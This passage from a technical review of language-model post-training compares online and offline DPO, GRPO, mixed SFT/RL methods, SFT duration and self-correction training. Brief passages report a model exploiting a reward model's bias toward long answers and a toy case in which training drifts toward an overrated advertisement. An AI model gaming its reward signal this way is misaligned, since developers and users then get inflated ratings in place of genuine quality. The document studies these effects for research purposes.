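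For ordinary requests, the team used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and a reward model with 8 billion parameters. For DPO, they paired the highest-reward answer to each prompt with the lowest-reward one. The results are preference ratings by two versions of GPT-4, and the AlpacaEval scores include a correction for answer length.

| Training | Copy refreshed | AlpacaEval (GPT-4) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) |
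|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | every update | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | every update | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Training on fresh samples from the current model mattered far more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. On Math500, online DPO beat offline DPO by 5.0 points and GRPO by 0.6 points, the latter within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as judge, it beat offline DPO by 23.4 points and GRPO by 3.7. Refreshing the samples occasionally was mostly enough, though one result suggests that refreshes can be too infrequent. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as judge, the model scored 7.4 points lower when samples were refreshed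 every 10 updates than when they were refreshed every update.

How long the copy can go between refreshes also depends on the task. Training was unstable with a refresh every 100 updates in the chat runs, where 32 updates covered all the prompts. Longer gaps save time where they work, because the copy can generate answers for many future updates in parallel.

The comparison in the mathematics runs may be confounded because semi-online and online DPO also refreshed the reference model, which let them move further from the starting checkpoint, while offline DPO kept it fixed. When the team kept it fixed in an online mathematics run, the answers became very short and scored worse. The chat runs avoid this confound because none of them refreshed the reference model, and they show an even larger benefit from fresh samples. But answers in those runs grew longer as the model exploited the reward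 model's bias toward longer answers, so some of the higher ratings may reflect length despite the correction for it.

Training on fresh samples also improves only the kinds of task in the training prompts. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and mathematics prompts together gave 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval, so adding mathematics did not lower the chat ratings.

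### Coverage: data wherever the model might go

One theory is that offline training needs data about every kind of answer the trained model might come to write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse the case in which the reference model wrote the stored pairs. They measure coverage by the largest factor by which a trained model $\pi$ could raise the probability of any answer:

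$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\; C$$

Coverage conditions limit how many times more likely a model can make any response than the reference model does. Global coverage requires this limit to hold for every possible model, while partial coverage requires it only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good result, whereas online RL needs only partial coverage if the reward model's scores are bounded.

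The bound on the scores limits how far online RL can go. If every score lies between $-R$ and $R$, the reference model achieves at least $-R$ on the KL-penalised objective, because it pays no penalty. Any other model achieves at most $R-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$. The best model must do at least as well as the reference model, so

$$R-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\ge -R \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

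DPO has no such limit, because it never measures the KL divergence on the model's own answers. A more extreme version of the earlier refusal example shows how far a model can then drift. It is adapted from a toy case in Xu and colleagues' paper. The reference model answers the headache question carefully or recklessly with almost equal probability, and one time in a thousand it writes an irrelevant advertisement. In the only stored pair, the careful answer is preferred to the reckless one.

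| | Careful | Reckless | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 |
| One solution with the lowest possible DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The second model has a KL divergence of about 6 from the reference model. In online RL with $\beta=0.1$, that would incur a penalty of 0.6 points of reward, with no gain to offset it unless the reward model also scored advertisements highly. If the careful answer scores 1 and the advertisement scores 0, the advertisement almost disappears. If the reward model has never been trained on an advertisement and wrongly gives it a score of 2, the best solution under online RL writes it 98 per cent of the time. Online training therefore depends on a reward model that stays reasonably accurate on answers near the reference model.

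The theory predicts that DPO will improve if it also penalises KL divergence on fresh samples, even unlabelled ones. Song and colleagues tested this with a method called HyPO. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise posts, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the reference ones 50.5 per cent of the time, against 44.4 per cent for DPO's, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. On general chat with Llama 3 8B, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 28.4 to 30.7. HyPO still did worse than published PPO results on the summaries, so the KL penalty closed only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

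The shuffling experiment is harder to explain with this theory. The shuffled data contained all the answers from the online run, yet offline training on them barely improved results on three of the four datasets.

### The gap between judging and producing

Swamy, who worked on the coverage paper, later argued that coverage is not the whole explanation. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove that online and offline training have the same solution if the reward model and the language model can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. This holds however few pairs there are. They then look for the reason that the two methods give different results in practice.

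The experiments trained Pythia models to summarise posts. The offline and online versions both used the DPO loss with the same settings, SFT checkpoint and human comparisons. For the online version, the model generated 25 answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on those comparisons picked the best and worst. The online version performed better, and a round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online version barely improved its results, so its advantage is unlikely to come from having more samples.

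Swamy and colleagues propose that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. Suppose a maze has 100 squares, and the training data are 20 pairs of routes, each with one route that reaches the exit and one that runs into a wall. A judge can learn from these pairs that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A model that produces routes needs to learn the right direction at every square, but the routes in the data may pass through only 60 of them. If the model tries new routes and the judge scores them, it can learn the directions for the other 40 without new labels from people.

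In this account, the reward model learns a simple rule from limited data, and RL then searches for a model that satisfies it. Offline training has to learn directly from the same data how to produce answers, which is a more complicated skill. This explanation also fits the findings that reward models ranked unseen pairs more accurately than DPO models did, and that a much smaller reward model picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the size of the language model.

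Some answers are harder to judge. On a wider set of tasks, Ivison and colleagues found that choosing the best of 16 answers raised the average score by 5.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and by 10.3 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model was evidently better at recognizing good answers. The theory predicts that online training helps little when judging an answer takes as much skill as writing it.

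Access to a judge doesn't by itself explain why the samples need refreshing. In the Meta experiments, the offline runs used the same checker or reward model as the online runs, with answers from the starting model, but did worse. Tang and colleagues' shuffled pairs were labeled by the online run's judge, and offline training on them also did worse than online training.

The maze example suggests how the two theories fit together. A model that keeps hitting a wall near the entrance never reaches the squares near the exit, so a judge that scores only those early attempts can't teach it the later turns. Once the model has learned the first turns, new attempts go further and the judge can correct new mistakes. A judge helps only with the answers it scores, and refreshing the samples gives it different answers to score. The model can make many attempts between refreshes as long as they still reach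 the part of the maze it needs to learn next.

### Safety preferences and long agent tasks

The more recent reports on Apertus 1.5 and Ministral 3, described earlier, also support online over offline DPO. The evidence on safety is more mixed. The gap on harmlessness was among the smaller ones in the DeepMind study, PPO's average safety lead over DPO depended on one unusual dataset, and with careful filtering, 95.8 per cent of offline DPO's answers were safe. One possible reason is that a plain refusal is about as easy to write as to recognise, so a judge can help little. An answer to a risky question that is both safe and useful is harder to write, and only PPO scored well on both safety and usefulness. A developer who mainly wants firm refusals may therefore need fewer fresh samples than one who wants a model to discuss drug doses with patients.

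None of the controlled comparisons above covers long agent tasks, but there is reason to expect stored data to stop matching the current model's behaviour sooner in them. Suppose an update changes the model's choice on 1 per cent of turns. A single-turn answer would then stay the same 99 per cent of the time, but an episode of 249 turns, the median for software engineering in Microsoft AI's measurements, would stay the same throughout only 8 per cent of the time.

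Lanchantin and colleagues nevertheless suggest semi-online training for agents, because the model can keep learning while slow rollouts finish. Asynchronous systems already do something similar. Beam was trained on tokens that were on average five versions old, a much shorter delay than the 100 updates that worked for mathematics.

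## How much supervised training should precede reinforcement learning, and whether to mix the two

Developers who use both SFT and online RL usually finish one before starting the other. Since 2025, researchers have proposed mixed-policy methods, which combine expert demonstrations with the model's own rollouts in a single training stage. During RL, the model learns nothing from a question on which every rollout fails, but a demonstration can provide a successful response to learn from. SFT can damage skills the model already has, and training on its own rollouts may protect them.

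### How LUFFY, ReLIFT and SRFT combine demonstrations with rollouts

LUFFY adds a demonstration to the group of answers that GRPO compares, so the model imitates most when it can't solve the problem itself. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, grouped seven rollouts with one solution from DeepSeek-R1 for each mathematics problem. If all seven rollouts fail, the group's mean reward is 1/8, so the demonstration has an advantage of 0.875 and each failed rollout has −0.125. If six succeed, the mean is 7/8, and the demonstration's advantage falls to 0.125, the same as any other correct answer's.

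LUFFY also changes how much each token of the demonstration counts. GRPO weights a token by its current probability divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Yan and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's probabilities to 1 for convenience, which leaves only $p$, the probability under the model in training. Tokens that this model finds unlikely then hardly count, although they may contain the reasoning it lacks, and in early tests its answers quickly became less varied. Yan and colleagues therefore replaced $p$ with $p/(p+0.1)$, which gives each token's log-probability gradient a weight of

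$$w(p)=\frac{0.1\,p}{(p+0.1)^2}$$

The weight of a token with probability 0.01 rises from 0.01 to 0.08, while the weight of a token with probability 0.9 falls from 0.9 to 0.09.

ReLIFT alternates between RL and SFT updates. In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) first trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and another with RL, for 120 steps each. RL helped more on questions the original model often solved, while SFT helped more on questions it had failed in all eight attempts. SFT also made the model fail some questions it had solved before. ReLIFT therefore runs GRPO and sets aside the questions on which every rollout fails. Once it has enough expert solutions to those questions to fill a batch, it takes one SFT step on them.

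SRFT adds an SFT loss and an RL loss in every batch. The balance between them depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026, *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*).

All three methods used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 46,000 problems with DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The published scores all measure capability. LUFFY averaged 6.4 points higher than earlier RL methods on six mathematics benchmarks and 6.2 points higher on three tests of other subjects. ReLIFT averaged 52.6 on five mathematics benchmarks and one general one, higher than SFT alone, RL alone or SFT followed by RL. SRFT averaged 53.2 on the same six mathematics benchmarks as LUFFY. On these figures, combining the stages looked better than running them in sequence.

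### Two software bugs in the baselines

Limozin and colleagues found that the SFT models in these comparisons were weaker than they should have been, mainly because of a bug in DeepSpeed, a library for training on many processors. When GPU memory is short, DeepSpeed can keep the optimiser's data in ordinary computer memory. The program splits a large batch into micro-batches and should add up their gradients before updating the weights. From September 2024, it copied only the first micro-batch's gradients to ordinary memory. With four micro-batches per update, three-quarters of the data therefore had no effect, and no error message appeared.

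The other bug was in how OpenRLHF, a popular post-training library, averaged the loss. The library took the mean within each mini-batch and then the mean of those means. If one mini-batch has 1,000 answer tokens and another has 4,000, each token in the smaller one counts four times as much.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and then together, and repeated the SFT stage three times for each version. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 48.3 to 49.1 when they fixed only the averaging, to 53.4 when they fixed only the optimiser, and to 54.0 when they fixed both. Training with verl, an independent library without the DeepSpeed optimiser bug, gave 53.8. The mixed-policy methods also ran on verl, so the optimiser bug lowered only the scores of the baselines they were compared with.

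LUFFY's SFT baseline used the affected software. ReLIFT's probably did too, but Ma and colleagues had not released their exact settings. SRFT's baseline had a different problem. Its learning rate was one-tenth of that in the other studies, and its batch was twice as large. With those settings, SFT scored 48.3 instead of 53.8, and this difference accounts for most of SRFT's apparent lead over SFT.

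### Results after the correction

When run on working software, SFT followed by RL did better in mathematics than every mixed-policy method tested. The first column below gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks, and the second gives its average on three tests of science and general knowledge. The third gives Llama-3.1-8B's average on five mathematics benchmarks. Prefix-RFT has the model complete partial expert solutions, and HPT switches to SFT when all the rollouts for a question fail.

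| Training | Mathematics (Qwen) | Other subjects (Qwen) | Mathematics (Llama) | Operations (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 | $2.43\times10^{19}$ |
| SFT, then 50 RL steps | 55.6 | 59.2 | – | $3.63\times10^{19}$ |
| SFT, then 500 RL steps | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 | about $1.4\times10^{20}$ |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 14.4 | $6.65\times10^{19}$ |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 59.5 | 15.6 | $8.76\times10^{19}$ |
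| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 | – |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 | – |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 | – |

Most of the mixed-policy scores come from the original papers. Limozin and colleagues retrained LUFFY and ReLIFT once each, and the table uses those results for Llama and for ReLIFT's mathematics score. For LUFFY on Qwen, the table uses the published mathematics score of 50.1, which is higher than the 46.3 from their own run.

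Limozin and colleagues don't give the total compute for the 500-step run, which scored 57.0, but their method of counting implies about $1.4\times10^{20}$ operations, twice as many as LUFFY. The 50-step run is therefore the fairer comparison. It used a higher learning rate, took 45 per cent fewer operations than LUFFY and still beat SRFT by 2.4 points in mathematics. Its advantage in processor time is probably larger, because generation is slow and it generated only about a fifth as many tokens as LUFFY.

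The gap is widest for Llama, which saw much less mathematics in pretraining than Qwen. After SFT, Llama began RL earning a reward on about 60 per cent of its attempts. When trained with LUFFY or ReLIFT instead, it started near zero and never passed 30 per cent in 500 steps. A single demonstration in each group evidently couldn't replace a full SFT stage.

RL also repaired some damage from SFT. The Qwen model scored 24.6 on GPQA after SFT, about chance on a four-option test, and 40.6 after RL.

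### Whether mixing could still help

SRFT kept a lead of 2.6 points over the sequential method on the other subjects. The experiments cover only mathematics training and two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also don't test one of ReLIFT's main attractions, that it needs few demonstrations. Ma and colleagues used 8,640, while Limozin and colleagues trained on all 46,000 three times. If doctors had to write every demonstration, a method that asks for one only when the model fails could be worth some loss of performance.

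Limozin and colleagues also leave open whether a mixed stage would help after proper SFT. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) partly answer this in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on demonstrations until its scores levelled off, then tried several methods from that checkpoint. Ordinary RL did best, raising the average mathematics score to 78.1, compared with a peak of 76.9 for SFT alone. SRFT failed to converge stably.

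Ding and colleagues also found that the benefit of mixing depended on the base model. HPT (UPT in their paper) learned faster than the other RL methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has extra mathematical pretraining, but did worse than plain GRPO on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. On the available evidence, SFT followed by RL is a better default than mixing the two when demonstrations are plentiful.

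### SFT until the validation loss levels off

If SFT comes first, developers still have to decide when to stop it. Ding and colleagues recommend continuing until the loss on held-out demonstrations stops falling. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, started RL from several SFT checkpoints and fitted a curve to each RL run:

$$P(x)=P_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{A-P_{\text{SFT}}}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/x)^{B}}$$

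Here $x$ is the compute used for RL, $P_{\text{SFT}}$ the score before RL, and $A$ the ceiling that the score would approach with unlimited RL. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible improvement, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. (The full version has a small correction for mismatches at the start of RL.)

Switching to RL after $7\times10^{19}$ operations of SFT gave a ceiling of 80.7. Switching after ten times as much SFT, when the validation loss was within 2 per cent of its minimum, raised the ceiling to 84.0. SFT alone scored 77.3 at that point, so RL could add up to 6.7 points.

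The same pattern appeared on tests outside mathematics. RL reached 51 per cent on GPQA from an early checkpoint and 57 per cent from a late one, although most of the late checkpoint's gain had come from SFT. When Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, the best score after RL was 65.5 with an early switch and 70.4 with a late one.

More demonstrations also helped. With only 1,000 examples, Qwen reached 74.1 after very little SFT and then stopped improving. With the full set, it needed 76 times as much compute to reach that score, but it continued to 77.3 and had more room to improve through RL (7.3 points on average, against 4.9). With 102,000 examples, harder problems gave better results than easy ones. Across the datasets, a lower minimum validation loss predicted a higher ceiling (correlation −0.92).

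SFT can go on too long. On the easy set of 102,000 examples, the ceiling was highest when the loss had risen slightly above its minimum, but fell sharply once the loss had risen 10 per cent or more.

The ceilings are extrapolations, and reaching them could take a lot of RL. If $B$ were 1, for example, a run would need nine times $C_{\text{mid}}$ to get 90 per cent of the possible improvement. The late switch also required about 29 times as much SFT compute as the whole SFT stage in Limozin and colleagues' experiment. A developer with a small budget may therefore do better to switch earlier, even if the ceiling is lower.

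### When a better SFT score leads to a worse final model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, warn against choosing an SFT method by its results before RL. They trained models on logic puzzles with many versions of the SFT loss, then ran the same RL on each checkpoint, which changed the ranking of the methods considerably. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a method that trained only on tokens to which the model already assigned high probability ranked first after SFT and last after RL.

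They attribute such reversals to a mismatch between the demonstrations and the model, which may rarely reach the demonstrated situations when it writes its own answers in RL. Imitating the first step of a solution helps little if the model can't carry out the remaining steps.

Their remedy, PEAR, gives each token a weight that depends on what comes after it:

$$G_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

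Here $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the demonstration, and $\gamma$, set to 0.999, reduces the influence of distant tokens. The SFT loss on token $t$ is multiplied by $G_t$. Suppose only two tokens follow token $t$. $\pi_\beta$ gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the model in training gives them 0.3 and 0.2. Ignoring $\gamma$, the weight on token $t$ is $(0.3/0.9)\times(0.2/0.8)$, or about 0.08. Zhang and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.92 and 1.35, so a weight gets close to zero only when many unlikely tokens follow.

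In one test, they ran SFT on one collection of logic puzzles and RL on another. The scores are percentages of new puzzles solved after RL:

| Model | RL without SFT | Ordinary SFT, then RL | PEAR, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.8 | 13.1 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8.0 | 49.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 15.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

PEAR improved every model, but even ordinary SFT was far better than none. The results therefore support changing the SFT method, and don't show that developers should do less SFT.

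On mathematics, PEAR raised the average score after RL by 4 to 6 points for three of the four models. For the fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, the score rose from 14 to 39. Zhang and colleagues attribute this larger gain to the large mismatch between that model and the new demonstrations, which came from Qwen3-8B. But the ordinary pipeline did unusually badly with this model, scoring only 1 per cent on AIME 2024, so part of the gain may reflect a poor baseline.

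The weight has to take account of the whole continuation. When Zhang and colleagues weighted each token only by its own probability ratio, the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics score after RL fell from 36 to 30 per cent. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, got good results from weighting individual tokens, but they took the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model made before SFT. If the probabilities come from the model being trained, tokens that start out likely get larger updates, become more likely still and get even larger weights. With the frozen copy, scores after RL were up to 9.57 points higher than with the other SFT methods they tested.

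These methods reduce the influence of text to which the model assigns low probability, whereas LUFFY's adjustment increases the influence of unlikely tokens. Both can be reasonable, because an unlikely token may be the start of a method the model needs to learn or of one it can't carry out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty for specialised subjects, where a drug name may be improbable only because it was rare in the pretraining data. A second version of their method uses each token's rank in the model's predictions instead of its raw probability.

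### Brief SFT for unfamiliar biology

The case for brief SFT comes from *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (Fesser, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of over 100 models trained on three tasks: tracing the effect of a DNA variant, choosing a drug target from RNA data and predicting what a protein does. The researchers tested each model on familiar material and on material absent from training, such as new molecular pathways, diseases or species.

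Longer SFT helped mainly with the familiar material. On the DNA task, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on familiar pathways rose from about 68 per cent after one pass over the data to 90 per cent after sixteen. Its accuracy on unfamiliar pathways peaked at 73 per cent after two to four passes and fell to 68 per cent by the thirty-second pass. RL from a good SFT checkpoint improved accuracy on both, but more on unfamiliar pathways.

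Fesser and colleagues then divided a fixed total of eight passes over the data between SFT and RL in different proportions. One to three passes of SFT followed by five to seven of RL generally worked best on unfamiliar cases. On the DNA task, such mixtures reached about 78 per cent, while eight passes of SFT gave 71 per cent with Qwen and 68 per cent with Google's Gemma. RL alone also did worse than the mixtures.

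Fesser and colleagues point out that the passes did not take equal amounts of compute. By Limozin and colleagues' counting method, one pass of GRPO with eight rollouts takes about 11 times as many operations as one pass of SFT on answers of the same length. At that rate, one pass of SFT and seven of RL would take more than nine times as many operations as eight passes of SFT. The experiment is good evidence that a little SFT makes RL work better, but weak evidence about how to divide a fixed compute budget.

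### How far the findings agree

Much of the conflict between the mathematics and biology results arises because "more SFT" can mean either more examples or more passes through the same ones. Ding and colleagues got their highest ceiling from 889,000 different examples. The biology models that got worse on unfamiliar cases had trained repeatedly on the same examples, roughly a thousand in the DNA and RNA tasks and 20,000 in the protein task. When Fesser and colleagues instead increased the number of protein examples from 4,000 to 20,000 and made a single pass, performance on unfamiliar species rose and then levelled off, without the decline that repetition caused. Repetition can also do harm in mathematics, as Ding and colleagues' easy dataset shows. The results of both studies therefore support adding new demonstrations over making further passes through old ones.

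The target task explains some of the remaining differences. A method for solving equations still works when the numbers change, but an unfamiliar disease may involve a mechanism that no demonstration covered. A validation set of familiar material can't detect that problem. Validation performance led Fesser and colleagues to choose the small DNA model's SFT checkpoint after eight passes, although accuracy on unfamiliar pathways had peaked by the fourth. Ding and colleagues' rule could therefore stop SFT too late if the model will face cases unlike its training data. A safer rule would measure performance on held-out cases that differ from the training data in the way real ones will.

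Zhang and colleagues compared different losses on the same demonstrations, so their reversals are compatible with the rule. Among models trained with the same loss, a lower validation loss can be a good guide to the result after RL, even if scores are misleading for comparing different losses.

The source of the data explains less, since long SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions raised the final scores even though they differ greatly from what Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.2 3B would write. Perhaps a model that trains on enough of these solutions learns to complete similar ones itself, so the mismatch shrinks. Zhang and colleagues made only one pass over about 100,000 examples, which may have left their models able to begin a solution in the source's style but not to finish it. Nobody has tested this explanation by applying PEAR with different amounts of SFT.

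Diverse answers plausibly help RL, because it needs some attempts at a problem to succeed and others to fail. An SFT method that makes the model repeat its most likely answer can raise the score on a single attempt but leave too little difference between attempts for RL to learn from. Wang and colleagues raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by nearly 15 percentage points by taking token weights from the frozen model instead of the model in training. But Zhang and colleagues found that success over many attempts did not reliably predict the ranking after RL.

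The most direct test is to run a short stage of RL from several SFT checkpoints and compare the results on the intended tasks. This need not take much compute. In Limozin and colleagues' experiment, 50 steps of RL used half as much compute as SFT and produced most of the improvement in mathematics that 500 steps did.

All these studies used tasks with checkable answers, and their main results measure capability. None establishes how much SFT should come before RL with a learned reward for helpfulness or safety.

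### A mathematical model of the three stages

In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) study this question with a model simple enough to analyse with equations. Pretraining finds useful features in unlabelled data. The learner then uses those features to make a series of $T$ yes-or-no decisions. In SFT, it receives a label for every decision, but some labels are wrong. In RL, it receives a reward only if all $T$ decisions are correct.

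If each decision is right with probability $P$, an RL episode of $T$ decisions leads to an update with probability $P^T$. For twelve decisions, that is 0.02 per cent when $P$ is 0.5 and 28 per cent when it is 0.9. RL therefore begins with a long plateau in which updates are rare. SFT improves $P$ from the first example, so even a short SFT stage shortens the plateau. Patel and colleagues saw the same effect in OLMo-2 1B on school mathematics problems, where reward stayed near zero at first with RL alone but rose sooner after SFT. In the mathematical model, longer SFT also improved RL's final result.

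They then searched for the best way to divide a compute budget among pretraining, SFT and RL. Pretraining received the largest share at every budget, while RL's share first grew with the budget and then shrank. The later decline fits their finding that longer SFT improves the eventual result of RL, which makes longer SFT worthwhile once there is enough compute to get past the plateau. Using all three stages worked better than leaving out SFT or RL.

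Noisier labels shifted the balance towards RL. In one version of the model, if a fraction $\epsilon$ of the SFT labels are wrong, the error rate after unlimited SFT can't fall below

$$e_\epsilon=\frac{\arccos(1-2\epsilon)}{\pi}$$

however good the pretraining. With 5 per cent of labels wrong the limit is 14 per cent, and with 20 per cent wrong it is 30 per cent. The rewards in RL contain no errors at all, so the model builds in an advantage for RL that a software test might have but a reward model trained on human comparisons would not.

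The model also assumes that an SFT episode and an RL episode take the same compute, and that labels are free and unlimited. In practice, RL takes much more compute per example and good demonstrations may run out, so the exact shares are less useful than the explanation of why RL benefits from SFT.

### A scaling law from chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the division between pretraining and RL in real language models, using chess to keep the experiments affordable. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then used the same SFT procedure to teach every model to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles with GRPO, rewarding them only if every move was correct.

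From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they derived a formula for the share of puzzles solved in one attempt:

$$R=f(L)+g(N,D)\,\big(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$L$ is the loss after pretraining, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of pretraining tokens, $C_{\text{RL}}$ the compute used for RL and $C_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount. A lower pretraining loss raises $f$, the score when RL compute equals $C_{\text{ref}}$, and more pretraining data raises $g$, the improvement from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

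For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew. When Shen and colleagues used the formula to choose the model size as well, RL's share rose from about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters to 28 per cent at 680 million.

A simplified version shows why the share rises. If the score were $a\log C_{\text{pre}}+b\log C_{\text{RL}}$, where $C_{\text{pre}}$ is the compute used for pretraining, the best share for RL with constant $a$ and $b$ would be $b/(a+b)$ at every budget. With $a=4$ and $b=1$, that is 20 per cent. But more pretraining data makes RL more productive, which raises $b$, and a model of fixed size eventually gains less from extra data, which lowers $a$. If $a$ falls to 3.5 and $b$ rises to 1.3, the share becomes 27 per cent.

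The result depends on how performance is measured. When a model had 16 attempts at each puzzle, RL added little except in the smallest model, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. On hard puzzles, RL greatly raised the probability of some correct moves that had almost disappeared after SFT, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves that were already likely. In a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, longer pretraining led to higher scores and faster improvement under RL, which fits the formula's general pattern. That experiment did not test how best to divide compute between pretraining and RL.

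In both accounts, RL should get a small share of a small budget and a larger share as the budget grows. With further growth, RL's share eventually falls in Patel and colleagues' model but keeps rising in the chess results. The chess experiments could not have detected a shift from RL back to SFT, because they kept the SFT procedure fixed. The chess formula is also a straight-line approximation to a curve that flattens as scores approach their limit, so it may overstate the value of RL at very large budgets. Testing whether RL's share peaks in real models would require varying all three stages together, with enough new demonstrations to make longer SFT worthwhile.

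## Which stages teach a model to correct its own mistakes

Even a well-trained model sometimes gives a wrong first answer, and the training stages differ in how well they teach it to detect the error. Self-correction, in the strict sense, means improving a first answer without outside feedback. This excludes rewriting a program after a failed test or changing advice after a user objects, because the feedback already indicates that something is wrong. A model that rereads its own advice about ibuprofen and corrects a dose that is too high has to find the error as well as fix it.

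### Counting what a second attempt changes

Suppose three models each answer 100 problems. We then tell them to look for errors and answer again, without saying which answers were wrong.

| Model | Right at first | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 14 | 2 | 62 |
| B | 62 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| C | 70 | 6 | 14 | 62 |

Models A, B and C have the same second-attempt accuracy, but only model A corrects itself. Model B repeats its first answers, and model C's first answers are more accurate than its second. Researchers therefore report how often the second attempt changes a wrong answer to a right one, and how often it does the reverse, as well as the final score.

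Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers the model fixes and $b$ the share of right answers it spoils. The second attempt changes accuracy by

$$(1-a)f-ab,\qquad\text{which is positive only if}\qquad \frac{f}{b}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A model that is right half the time becomes more accurate by revising its answers if it fixes wrong ones at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time must fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones, because more accurate models have fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

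### Why SFT on corrections failed

The founding result is SCoRe, a method that Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind and described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They first tried SFT. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered each competition problem from the MATH benchmark twice, and they built two kinds of training set from its answers. One, following a method called STaR, kept only the attempts in which the model corrected a wrong answer. The other, Pair-SFT, paired a wrong answer with a separately generated right answer to the same problem. They also made a version of each that added examples in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes. The scores are percentages of 500 test problems.

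| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right–right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right–right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

For every wrong answer the untrained model fixed, it changed more than three right answers to wrong ones. At best, SFT taught it to leave its answers alone, and the last version in the table never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

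The second problem was distribution shift, a mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and the mistakes the trained model makes. During Pair-SFT, the model got steadily better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, even on new problems, but it got worse at correcting the first answers it now wrote itself.

Online RL removes the mismatch because the model practises on its current mistakes, but ordinary RL over two attempts also collapsed. Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, expecting it to improve more than the first. Both improved together, and the model soon stopped changing its answer on the second attempt. A model can earn full reward on the training problems either by learning to correct itself or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. The reward does not favour self-correction, though only a model that has learned it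 can recover from a mistake on a new problem.

### SCoRe's two RL stages

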